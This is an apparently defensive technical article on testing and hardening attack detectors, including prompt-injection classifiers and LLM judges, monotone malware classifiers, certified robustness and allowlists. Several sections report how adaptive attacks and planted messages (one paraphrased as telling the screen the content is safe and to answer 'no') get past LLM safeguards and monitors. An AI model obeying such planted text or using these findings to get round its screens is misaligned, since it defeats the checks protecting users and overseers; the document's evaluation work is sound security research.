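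These detection rates are upper limits, because the attacks were fixed in advance and Liu chose each threshold using the test data. Biswas (2026) reports in *Confidently Wrong* that most attacks can get through when attackers adapt to such classifiers, although many then stop working on the protected model.

### Harmless text that looks suspicious

*InjecGuard* (2024) describes over-defence, in which a classifier learns to treat words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", as proof of an attack, and so flags harmless prompts that contain them. The paper measures this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three such words.

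Biswas set each screen's threshold so that the screen flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then ran it on NotInject. Protect AI's classifier flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts, the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%, and a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B flagged 3%. The classifiers' thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, far below the usual default of 0.5. A customer who kept the default would see fewer false positives but miss more attacks.

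Larger models built for screening can have the same problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a model called Granite flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Several other models flagged few or none.

*InjecGuard* also presents a classifier, now called PIGuard, that was trained to avoid over-defence. But Liu found that PIGuard, at its default threshold, flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, which contain few of the usual suspicious words. It gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. A single flagged output can stop a task, so PIGuard would have interrupted 60% of the tasks even without an attacker.

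Protect AI's classifier flagged little ordinary text (0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails) but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs. A classifier that Biswas trained on embeddings flagged nearly every document of an unfamiliar kind, whether or not it contained an attack. Such high false positive rates aren't inevitable, since Prompt Guard 2 and Horizon-Labs flagged less than 1% of the harmless outputs in both of Liu's environments.

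### Small classifiers compared with judges

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, compared both kinds of screen on 929 prompts. They work for GovTech, a Singapore government agency that uses their judge to protect public service chatbots, so they were evaluating their own system. The 770 harmless prompts came from real users and included commands that resemble attacks. GPT-4o generated the other 159 prompts by repeatedly refining attacks on the chatbots.

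The false positive rates below follow from the precision and detection rates that Le and colleagues report:

| Screen | Detection rate | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 16% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Protect AI | 40% | 17% | 0.04 |
| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (in use) | 87% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 79% | 0.4% | 4.0 |

The judges made far fewer errors of both kinds. However, the test favored them, because many of the attacks disguised a harmful request as fiction or research, and the judges had detailed instructions to look past this. The set of attacks was also small. The published figures for another product, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, imply that it flagged about 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the attacks, which suggests a mistake in the set-up.

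A larger comparison by researchers at eBay, *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It tested a GPT-5.5 judge and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 examples. At the default threshold, the judge caught 83% of attacks and the classifiers each caught less than 10%, with false positive rates between 10% and 14% for all three. When limited to 1% false positives, even the judge caught only 8% of attacks.

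About 86% of the attacks in that study came from BIPIA, which probably makes the classifiers look worse than they are. Biswas left out many of BIPIA's attacks because they insert ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation. A screen for malicious instructions might reasonably let these pass.

Judges don't always catch more attacks than small classifiers. In Liu's two agent environments, the two small judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks, fewer than Horizon-Labs' 308-million-parameter classifier. Both judges were much weaker models than GPT-5.5, but the result shows that a small classifier trained on the right kind of text can compete.

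A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on the wording of its question, which a customer can change. When Fomin tried four wordings with the same model, the share of hidden injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

### What dropping the generative model changes

The clearest advantage of a classifier over a language model judge is that it doesn't follow instructions in the text it screens. Biswas tested this by adding a short message to about 210 malicious inputs, which claimed that the content was safe and instructed the screen to answer "no". The share of attacks missed rose from 71% to 81% for the Qwen judge, but fell from 56% to 4% for Prompt Guard 2 and from 68% to 19% for Protect AI's classifier. The classifiers caught more attacks because the added words resembled the attacks in their training data, which is also why they flag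 harmless prompts that contain "ignore".

An encoder classifier also gives repeatable answers, whereas Le and colleagues found that their judges sometimes gave different verdicts on identical input, even with random word choice switched off.

The third gain is speed, which also lowers cost. In the eBay tests, Prompt Guard 2 took about 0.04 seconds per input and the GPT-5.5 judge took 3.9 seconds, including network delays. An assistant that screens 20 emails one after another would wait less than a second for the classifier and more than a minute for the judge. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) make the same case for their company's classifiers, which have about 400 million parameters and can run on standard processors. They report that these classifiers balance accuracy and speed better than GPT-4o, but this is a vendor's measurement of its own product.

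A small classifier that doesn't generate text can still have gaps in its training data and flag harmless text, and an attacker can still test attacks on a copy of it. Using one in place of a generative model can also make detection worse, because a large general-purpose model often recognises attacks that weren't in the small classifier's training data.

### Combining several screens

Many products, including Lakera's, therefore use several layers, so that each can cover a weakness of the others. Biswas's experiment supports this reasoning. The message that misled the judge made the classifiers more likely to raise an alarm, so an attacker would need a message that gets past both.

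If the company blocks every message that either screen flags, it catches at least as many attacks as the better screen alone, and the false positive rate is at most the sum of the two. With Prompt Guard and the Gemini judge from the Singapore study, that means a detection rate of at least 87% and a false positive rate of at most 9%. But this saves little time, because most mail is harmless and the judge still has to check everything the classifier passes.

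A classifier saves time only if it approves most messages by itself. Lan and colleagues tested a system in which the classifier handled the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to the GPT-5.5 judge. The share of missed attacks fell to 1% only when the judge received more than 91.8% of all inputs. The combined system then blocked at least 40% of harmless inputs, partly because the researchers had set the judge to be extremely strict.

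The main problem was that the classifier was rarely uncertain about the attacks it missed. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave those attacks an average attack probability of only 1%. Choosing a detector by the type of request, instead of by the classifier's confidence, might work better. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) presents a system that chooses a detector for each request before running any. It took 0.88 seconds per request, compared with 1.46 seconds for always using a GPT-4o judge.

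Adding more layers of the same kind helps less. When Le and colleagues combined different LLM judges, the best pair had an F1 score only 0.024 higher than its better judge alone, and every group of four did worse than the best three judges within it. Liu recommends using even the best classifiers as one of several defences, including some that don't depend on recognising an attack, such as keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions.

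## Hardening measures and what they guarantee

Setting the mail filter's two negative weights to zero permanently stops the padding attack, because no added word can then lower the score. This follows from the arithmetic, and no number of test messages could have established it. The guarantee covers only added words. Other hardening measures also cover some changes and leave others open, and most make the detector less accurate on ordinary traffic. Some come with a proof, while others have only held up against the attacks that researchers tried.

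### Scores that added content can't lower

A detector is monotone if adding features to an input never lowers its score. In symbols, if x′ has every feature of x and possibly more, then

s(x′) ≥ s(x)

A filter that adds up weights is monotone if none of its weights is negative. With no negative weights and its threshold still at 4.0, the mail filter treats four messages like this:

| Message | Original filter | Hardened filter |
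|---|---|---|
| Original scam | 6.5, blocked | 6.5, blocked |
| Scam padded with "thanks" and "meeting" | 3.5, delivered | 6.5, blocked |
| Scam with "bill" instead of "invoice" | 3.5, delivered | 3.5, delivered |
| Genuine bill with "invoice", a link and "thanks" | 2.5, delivered | 4.5, blocked |

The scam that says "bill" still gets through because the scammer removed a suspicious word, and removing features can lower a monotone score. The change also causes the filter to block the genuine bill.

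*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides et al., 2018) applied this idea to Windows malware. The researchers considered whether an attacker could easily change each kind of feature, and in which direction. Malware that reads a certain file probably needs to, but any program can read extra files and ignore them, so this feature is easy to add and hard to remove. The researchers kept about half of their 200,000 features and dropped those that an attacker could change either way, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

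They redefined some features to make them fit. An attacker can strip a digital signature from a program but can't easily get one from Microsoft, so the feature records whether the signature is missing. An attacker can also switch packing tools, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.

Incer and colleagues used data on 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained boosted trees on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. An ordinary detector using all the features caught an average of 74.6% of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% at 1.0%. They call the gap of about 13 points the cost of security, though part of it may come from the monotone detector using only half the features.

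They then recovered most of this loss by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one did. Across the five dates, the combination caught an average of about 75% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone accounted for 56%, and an attacker limited to changes that take little effort can't get any of those programs through, but the rest are as easy to disguise as before.

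Incer and colleagues derived their guarantee logically and didn't test it by attacking their detector. It depends on their judgement of which changes are easy for attackers. They concede, for example, that malware could probably do without a particular imported library, but not trivially. SPECTRA, which automatically finds substitutes for commands, shows how quickly a difficult change can become easy. The guarantee also doesn't cover new malware. The monotone detector trained in March 2013 caught 57% of malware at the time, but by June 2014 it caught only 44% and flagged 4.6% of harmless programs.

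Microsoft added monotone models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018 and later had three in use. Microsoft says they detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, but that one of them blocks malware that nothing else catches on an average of 200,000 devices a month. It also presents them as key to preventing attacks like the Cylance bypass, which appended text from a video game. Incer and colleagues had treated a trusted signature as evidence that a program is harmless, but Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures because some attackers obtain certificates by impersonating real businesses.

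Microsoft combines the outputs of all its models in another model. An attacker who adds harmless content can't lower the monotone models' scores but can still lower the others', so the guarantee may not extend to the final verdict. A language model trained by researchers at the security company Outflank generated malware that completely bypassed Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. This 2025 figure is for the whole product, so it doesn't show how the monotone models performed.

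The same idea works for detectors that watch a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) describes models in which each new line of the program's activity log can raise the score but never lower it, so a program that has set off an alarm can't cancel it by doing harmless things afterwards.

### Reducing the cost

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared ordinary and monotone detectors on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. Each of five simulated attacks could add at most 100 pieces of code from benign apps to a malicious app. The strongest attacker had full knowledge of the detector and chose the pieces that lowered the score most.

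| Design | F1 of ordinary version | F1 of monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The strongest attack got at least 96% of the detected malware past each ordinary version and none past the monotone versions. The researchers calculated how the added code would change the features instead of rebuilding the apps, but this doesn't affect the result for the monotone detectors, because adding features can't lower their scores.

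The researchers designed the detector in the last row themselves. A text encoder turns each feature, such as the name of a permission, into a list of numbers, and a small neural network converts that list into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the highest value across all the app's features. It then adds up these maximums using non-negative weights. A new feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so only the weights in the final sum need to be constrained, and the network that processes individual features can be as flexible as needed.

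An ordinary neural network needs the constraint in every layer. When Herzog and colleagues applied it only to the last layer, the F1 score fell from 37.5% to 17.5%, most of the drop that the full constraint causes, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

MalSets also reads features that first appear after training, which the other detectors ignore. Reading more features helps because a monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every benign app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues put the share of malware with this problem at 32% when detectors use the standard list of 10,000 features, and at 3% when they read every feature. But MalSets has an F1 of only 38.4%, so a detector that nobody can evade by adding code may still miss a lot of malware or raise many false alarms. The researchers exclude attackers who remove malicious features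 or poison the training data.

### Why the features have to fit

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out the conditions for this kind of guarantee. If none of the changes available to an attacker can lower any feature, and the detector is monotone, meaning its score never falls when features rise, then no series of those changes can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. They also proved the converse, that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone detector that uses suitably transformed features. The converse gives limited help in building a robust detector, because the transformed feature can be the score of a robust detector that someone has already built.

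Their experiments included features that don't meet the condition. They ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. With the features from EMBER, monotone boosted trees withstood all eight attacks on 73.5% of the programs, compared with 75.0% for ordinary boosted trees. EMBER's features include the proportion of a file that each byte value makes up, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes.

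Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features by hand that are difficult for an attacker to lower, such as the number of sections in a file. With these features, monotone boosted trees withstood every attack, but their AUC was only 0.762, compared with 0.927 with EMBER's features. An ordinary random forest using the same 40 features had an AUC of 0.946 and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of the programs. But its robustness isn't guaranteed, and attacks that run longer than the 60 seconds allowed here might succeed more often.

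They also propose a partial defense against substitution, which is to add together the counts of equivalent functions. If an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one, the first count falls and the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use the sum. In the mail filter, the owner could treat "invoice" and "bill" as one feature. The scam that says "bill" would then score 6.5 again, but a version that says "the amount you owe us" would still score 3.5 and get through.

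The program ERDALT learns which features to combine from examples of disguised malware. It withstood the attacks on 96.0% of programs, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary neural network, and had a slightly higher AUC. It needs examples of each kind of substitution, so it offers no guarantee against kinds missing from its training data.

### Spreading the weight

If a detector relies on many features about equally, an attacker has to change many of them. Suppose that no weight is larger than w, ignoring its sign. Changing k features that are either present or absent can then lower the score by at most

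k × w

The original scam scores 2.5 above the mail filter's threshold, and "invoice" has a weight of 3.0, so one change is enough to evade the filter. If no weight exceeded 0.5, five changes would lower the score to 4.0, which the filter still blocks, so the scammer would need at least six. But the filter would also need many more features, since five features with weights of 0.5 could not reach 4.0.

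Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, used this principle to build Sec-SVM, the hardened version of the DREBIN malware detector. They tested it on about 127,000 Android apps, with a simulated attacker who knew all the weights and could change individual features. At a false positive rate of 1%, DREBIN's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's took 15 changes to fall that far. Before any attack, Sec-SVM's detection rate was only slightly lower than DREBIN's.

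Sec-SVM's limit on how far each feature can move the score is mathematically guaranteed. But Pierazzi and colleagues showed that one piece of copied code can change many features at once. The strongest attack by Herzog and colleagues completely evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM also had a lower F1 score than DREBIN before the attack (26.9% compared with 30.5%).

Demontis and colleagues had identified a related weakness themselves. After enough changes, a malicious app's features look almost the same as a benign app's, and no choice of weights can then separate the two. They conclude that designers should choose features that are harder to manipulate.

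### Conserved features and retraining

Some features of an attack probably can't change without breaking it. In *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call these conserved features and use them to improve retraining. To retrain a detector, its owner attacks it, labels the disguised samples that evade detection as malicious, adds them to the training data and fits the detector again, repeating the process until the attack no longer succeeds.

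Tong and colleagues retrained PDF detectors this way using EvadeML, the program that evolves malicious PDFs. EvadeML could initially evade all three detectors: an early version of Hidost, a newer version meant to fix its weaknesses, and a version of PDFrate. After ten rounds, the retrained detectors resisted EvadeML even on files not used in training.

Producing working files takes time, so owners may prefer to simulate an attack by altering lists of feature values. When Tong and colleagues retrained both versions of Hidost on ordinary simulated attacks, the detectors were still not adequately protected against EvadeML. Many of the simulated attacks probably had combinations of feature values that no working malicious file could have. When the researchers stopped the simulation from changing conserved features, the retrained detectors were nearly as robust as those retrained on real files.

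They then tried a different attack program, MalGAN, which uses a neural network to generate disguises. The detectors retrained on EvadeML's files were vulnerable to it, but those retrained on simulated attacks with conserved features resisted it. Retraining on one attack program's output can therefore train a detector to recognise patterns specific to that program. Similarly, Kantchelian's hardened trees resisted one kind of change but became more vulnerable to others.

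One of the most effective fixes, which needed no retraining, was to change PDFrate's features so that each records only whether a file has a property, not how much of it. The detector then resisted EvadeML, probably in part because adding 70 fonts to a file now has the same effect as adding one.

Conserved features limit the attacker, but they don't necessarily distinguish malicious inputs from benign ones. A scammer's message must include a way to pay him, but so must every genuine supplier's bill. A detector needs other evidence to tell them apart, and the attacker may be able to change that evidence.

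Herzog and colleagues measured the effect of retraining over time by disguising all the new malware and letting each detector learn from disguised apps in its monthly updates. The strongest attack's success rate against one detector, DRMD, fell from 100% to 26%. Against boosted trees it fell only to 81%, and against DREBIN it stayed at 100%. An owner therefore can't assume that regular updates will eventually make a detector robust. The monotone detectors still let none of the disguised apps through.

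### Trees trained for the worst case

In 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed a method for training more robust decision trees. If a tree tests whether a file has more than ten fonts, ordinary training sends a file with nine fonts down the "no" branch. Their method accounts for the fact that an attacker could add two fonts and move the file to the "yes" branch. It selects tests that separate malicious and benign examples well even if the files close to the cut-off end up on whichever side makes the separation worse.

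This makes sense when an attacker can change each feature only slightly, but many attackers have no such limit. Herzog and colleagues tested LSE-Forest, a later tree ensemble built to resist changes of limited size, and their strongest attack evaded it completely. The attack could add up to 100 pieces of code, and each feature was either present or absent, so no change to a feature could be slight.

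### Verified properties

A program verifies a property by checking it for every possible change of a certain kind instead of testing a sample. The owner of the original mail filter can do this by hand for the addition of one listed word. "Thanks" lowers the original scam's score the most, but only to 4.5, so no single listed word can get the scam through. Adding two words can, because "thanks" and "meeting" together lower the score to 3.5.

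A neural network has too many possible inputs to check individually. Verification software instead calculates a lower bound on the network's score across a set of altered inputs. If that bound is above the detection threshold, none of those alterations can evade the classifier. Training can include the same calculation, so that the network learns to keep the bound high.

Chen, Wang and colleagues applied this approach to PDF malware in 2020. According to Herzog and colleagues, the verified properties include resistance to inserting pages from benign documents. This threat is realistic, since a single inserted page was sometimes enough to evade PDFrate. But a proof about inserted pages doesn't cover an attacker who also replaces or rearranges objects. Such proofs also usually apply to one starting file at a time, so they can show for how many test files the classifier resists such changes,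 but can't guarantee that it will for the next malicious file.

### Certificates from random deletion

RS-Del, which Huang, Marchant and colleagues published in 2023, certifies that no edit up to a certain size can change a verdict. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes random bytes from each, classifies each one and returns the majority verdict.

An invented example shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the detector deletes each byte with a probability of 0.99 and labels 95% of the copies of a malicious file malicious. An attacker then inserts k bytes. In a share 0.99ᵏ of the copies, all of the inserted bytes disappear, and those copies are just like copies of the original file. The share of copies that the detector labels malicious is therefore at least

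0.95 × 0.99ᵏ

This stays above one half for up to 63 inserted bytes, so no insertion up to that size can change the verdict, whatever the bytes are and however much the attacker knows about the detector. In practice, the owner estimates the 95% from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

The guarantee doesn't cover larger edits, which is a serious limitation for malware detection. Users don't inspect a program's bytes before running it, so an attacker can add as many as he likes. For this reason, Gimenez and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that edits will be small. They also say that the method in an earlier paper by the RS-Del team significantly reduced accuracy, which is plausible because the detector has to classify files with most of their bytes missing. The guarantee comes from a vote over copies of the file with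 bytes deleted at random, so it doesn't depend on determinism.

### What no detector can do

Fred Cohen, who did some of the earliest research on computer viruses in the 1980s, proved that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it is a virus. Suppose a detector D could. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P itself. P does nothing if D classifies it as a virus and spreads if D doesn't, so D is wrong about P in both cases.

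The argument depends on P predicting D's answer by running a copy of D. This works because D is deterministic, so the copy always gives the same answer as the original. Randomizing the detector's answers wouldn't make it reliable, because it would still be wrong about P some of the time.

Cohen's result rules out a detector that always finishes, never misses a virus, and never flags a harmless program. A detector can still catch every virus by flagging everything it can't prove harmless, but it will produce false positives. The result doesn't estimate how often a real detector will be wrong. It also concerns how programs behave, so it doesn't apply to a fraudulent bill, which works by persuading a person.

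Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a related proof about the guardrails that companies build around AI systems to block harmful requests. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that makes the system disregard them. It builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a mathematical theory built from a finite set of statements is either incomplete or contradictory.

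The claim is too broad as stated, because no prompt gets past a program that blocks them all. The proof must therefore assume that the system still accepts a wide range of requests in ordinary language. This fits Vassilev's explanation that language makes it ambiguous whether a request complies with a finite set of rules and gives attackers limitless ways to hide their intent.

The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find it or how long that would take. It also gives no reason to prefer a deterministic classifier to an LLM judge, since both are finite. Vassilev's own goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford, and reaching it depends on how hard evasion is, not on whether evasion is possible.

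### Enforcing a rule instead of recognising an attack

A detector tries to keep malicious inputs out of A, the set of inputs it accepts. A defender can instead remove inputs from M, the set of inputs that achieve the attacker's goal, so that accepting them does no harm.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever the user types as data. The database doesn't need to recognise hostile text, so rewriting an attack doesn't help.

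The guarantee holds only where programmers apply the method. It protects the values in a query, but not a table name that the program copies from user input into the command. The method also doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see the data. If a customer types someone else's account number, the database will look it up unless another rule prevents it.

An allowlist specifies what a system permits, and the system refuses everything else. A company might allow its computers to run only programs whose hashes are on an approved list. Appending text from a video game to a malicious program changes its hash, but neither version is on the list, so neither will run. The company doesn't need to know that the program is malicious. This also avoids Cohen's problem, because checking a list doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

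An allowlist inconveniences legitimate users, who can't run a new program until someone approves it. It also doesn't control what approved programs do. An attacker may be able to use a permitted download tool or exploit a flaw in a permitted application, much as Wagner and Soto's attacker took over a legitimate file server.

An allowlist must be deterministic. If it let one in every thousand unapproved programs run, an attacker could keep trying until one did. An allowlist that gives the right answer every time guarantees that only approved programs start, provided that the software enforcing it has no flaws and attackers can't change the list. A deterministic detector is just as consistent, but its answers are still guesses about whether an input is malicious.

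The company with the mail filter could set its payment software to send money only to bank accounts on an allowlist of approved suppliers, which neither the accountant nor the LLM assistant can change. The scammer can write "bill" instead of "invoice", pad his message with thanks, or hide instructions for the assistant in it, but the software won't pay him even if the message arrives and the assistant obeys it. He would first have to get his own account onto the list, perhaps by writing to the person who maintains it and posing as a supplier that has changed banks. Unless that person confirms the change some other way, such as by calling the supplier on a known number, the company is again relying on someone or something to recognise a fraudulent message.

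## Testing a claim of robustness

The company still needs a mail filter, because its allowlist protects only payments. Suppose a vendor offers a deterministic, non-generative filter and claims that it "blocks 99% of fraudulent mail". The company can check that claim in eight steps. Each step has a common mistake, which a reviewer can often spot in the vendor's own test report.

| Step | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
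|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the exact claim and version | Testing "the product" in general | No possible result would count as a failure |
| 2. List what the attacker can change, see and query | Using a label such as "black-box" instead of a list | Two testers would set up different tests |
| 3. Check that the detector and the target read inputs alike | Sending only tidy inputs | Nobody compared what the two programs extracted |
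| 4. Let the testers adapt to the detector | Replaying a fixed set of attacks | Every attack is older than the test |
| 5. Verify that altered attacks still work | Counting every benign label as an evasion | The results don't mention whether the attacks worked |
| 6. Inspect the update pipeline | Testing only the finished detector | The vendor can't say who labelled the latest examples |
| 7. Report detection at a fixed false positive rate | Giving one combined score | The report has an accuracy figure but no false positive rate |
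| 8. Retest after each change | Replaying only the attacks that prompted the change | The tested version is older than the installed one |

### Setting up the test

A claim is exact enough if the buyer can name a result that would refute it. For the mail filter, the claim might be, "Version 2.1, with its threshold at 4.0, blocks at least 95% of false bills from a scammer who knows the weights and can test 500 messages, and it blocks at most 0.1% of the company's ordinary mail." Determinism is a separate claim, which the buyer can test much more quickly by running the same messages twice and comparing the results.

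The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge, such as "white-box" and "black-box", are too vague for the second step. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares how researchers use them. A "white-box" attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another. One "black-box" attacker has no data for building a copy of the detector, while another starts with ready-made models for the same task.

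The list should also cover the system around the model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that the first ones could stop most attacks, often without machine learning, including attacks that used long series of queries. Testing only the last layer would make the system look easier to evade than it was.

In the third step, testers send irregular but valid inputs to both the detector and the target, then compare what each extracted. According to Xu and colleagues, some malware authors deliberately create malformed PDFs to confuse detectors' parsers, though the files still open in the victim's PDF reader.

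A detector can also discard the part of the input that matters. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, cuts each piece of code to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with generic labels. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can hide how much memory a program has reserved and how much data it will write there. Without both numbers, nobody can tell whether the code is safe. Similarly, a prompt screen that reads only the first 500 words of a message misses everything after them, which is a problem if the assistant reads the whole message.

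### Attacking the detector

Arp and colleagues recommend testing against an adaptive attacker who, where possible, has full knowledge of the detector. Defences that withstand existing attacks often fail this test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, for example, describes adapted attacks that defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018.

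Tests of defences for language models have had similar results, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences meant to block instructions planted in outside data. In the other, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the attacks reached success rates above 90% against a set of twelve defences. The detectors in that study included Protect AI's classifier, which generates no text. The attacks got past every detector, even when the researchers combined several.

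Testers can start with an automatic search like EvadeML, but Xu and colleagues warn that surviving it doesn't prove a detector robust, because a skilled attacker can make changes that a random search would miss. If the testers find no evasions, they should check that their search works, for example by dropping the requirement that the message still asks for money, so that even a thank-you note counts as a success. If the search still finds nothing, it is broken, because the filter accepts plenty of harmless mail.

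The test report should state how many hours the testers spent as well as how many queries they made. In a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winning team was the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries alone oversimplifies the effort an attack takes.

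How testers verify that an altered attack still works depends on its target. They can run malware in a sandbox. But a phishing page has to fool a person, so Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, studied how users perceive altered pages. For prompt injection, the test has to include the protected model. The evaluation of Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector, required the attacker both to get past the detector and to make the model perform a different task. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, most other defences lack this second check.

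### Repeated attempts and sample size

Suppose each new variant of an attack has an independent chance p of getting past the detector. The chance that at least one of n variants gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, 100 variants give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give him a 95% chance.

Real variants are rarely independent. If 100 messages contain "invoice", "urgent" and a link, and differ only in words with no weight, they all score 6.5 and amount to a single attempt. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

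An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same message to a deterministic filter. If a filter let each message through at random 1% of the time, sending one message 100 times would work as well as sending 100 variants. But a success against the deterministic filter is more useful, because the attacker can reuse it. If 10,000 companies run the same version with the same settings, a message that passes once will pass at all of them, whereas the random filter would let it through at about 100.

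Testers who find no evasions can use the same formula to set an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate were above 1%, 300 random trials would produce an evasion at least 95% of the time. After 300 trials without one, testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n trials without an evasion, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

The limit applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran. Suppose they pad the original scam with two random words from a 100,000-word dictionary, and only one of the roughly five billion possible pairs, "thanks" and "meeting", gets the scam through. The testers will almost certainly find no evasions in 300 trials, and they will be right that fewer than 1% of random pairs work, but a scammer who has seen the weights can work out which pair to use and succeed on the first try.

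### Updates and retesting

In the sixth step, the buyer asks how the vendor collects and labels the detector's examples. With the vendor's permission, testers can also try to poison a test copy of the detector, for example with harmless notes that mention invoices.

A new threshold, parser or set of training data can change a classifier's verdicts even if the product keeps its name. A change to the target, such as a new mail program that parses messages differently, can also change them.

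Replaying saved attacks shows only whether the detector now blocks those attacks. A filter that has learned to block "bill" may still accept "the amount you owe us", so testers also need time to try new attacks on each new version.

### False alarms at realistic rates

Suppose the company receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks. A filter with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 99 attacks and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate messages. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, are for actual attacks.

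Lowering the threshold can therefore add far more false alerts than real ones. If a lower threshold catches the one remaining attack but doubles the false positive rate to 2%, the company gets one more real alert and about 10,000 more false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, testers would need to run about 30,000 legitimate messages through the classifier without a false positive.

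Classifiers with similar combined scores, such as AUC, can perform very differently at the false positive rates that customers can tolerate. Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker with a simple support vector machine. Their AUCs were 0.984 and 0.986, but at a false positive rate of 2.9%, VulDeePecker caught 82% of the flawed code and the support vector machine caught 96%. Testers should also set the threshold on separate data before the test, because choosing it on the test data makes the results look better than they would be in use.

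### Errors in published evaluations

Arp and colleagues looked for ten common errors in 30 papers that applied machine learning to security, all from the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. The five most common errors were:

| Error | Share of papers at least partly affected |
|---|---|
| The data don't represent the inputs the detector will meet | 90% |
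| Training uses information that wouldn't be available in practice | 73% |
| The evaluation doesn't properly consider attacks on the detector itself | More than 50% |
| The evaluation takes place only in a laboratory, without discussing the limits of that | More than 50% |
| The performance measures don't suit the task | More than 50% |

Every paper had at least three of the ten errors, and authors discussed only 22% of the errors in their papers. All 49 authors who replied to a survey agreed that their own paper might have at least one. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which used a different list of errors to review security research involving LLMs, found that authors had discussed only 15.7% of the errors that were probably present.

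Arp and colleagues also measured how much unrepresentative data can inflate a result. They trained DREBIN's method on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it detected 96% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, the detection rate was 85%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten out of eleven apps were harmless. The first detector had partly learned to recognise the store, since Google Play's web address was one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app.

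Comparing a detector with a very simple one can reveal that the test is too easy. Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from neural networks, caught 88% of the malicious traffic in one recorded attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets over a ten-second period caught 99.6%. The attack changed the traffic so obviously that the recording couldn't show whether Kitsune's complexity was useful.

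### Test data from the wrong period

Researchers often divide their files at random into ten parts, train a detector on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. A detector tested this way may have trained on close relatives of the test files, including some that appeared later, which is an advantage no detector in use has.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It compared splitting the apps randomly into training and test sets with training on apps from 2014 and testing on those from later years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study, under the same title, to 259,230 apps and two more years.

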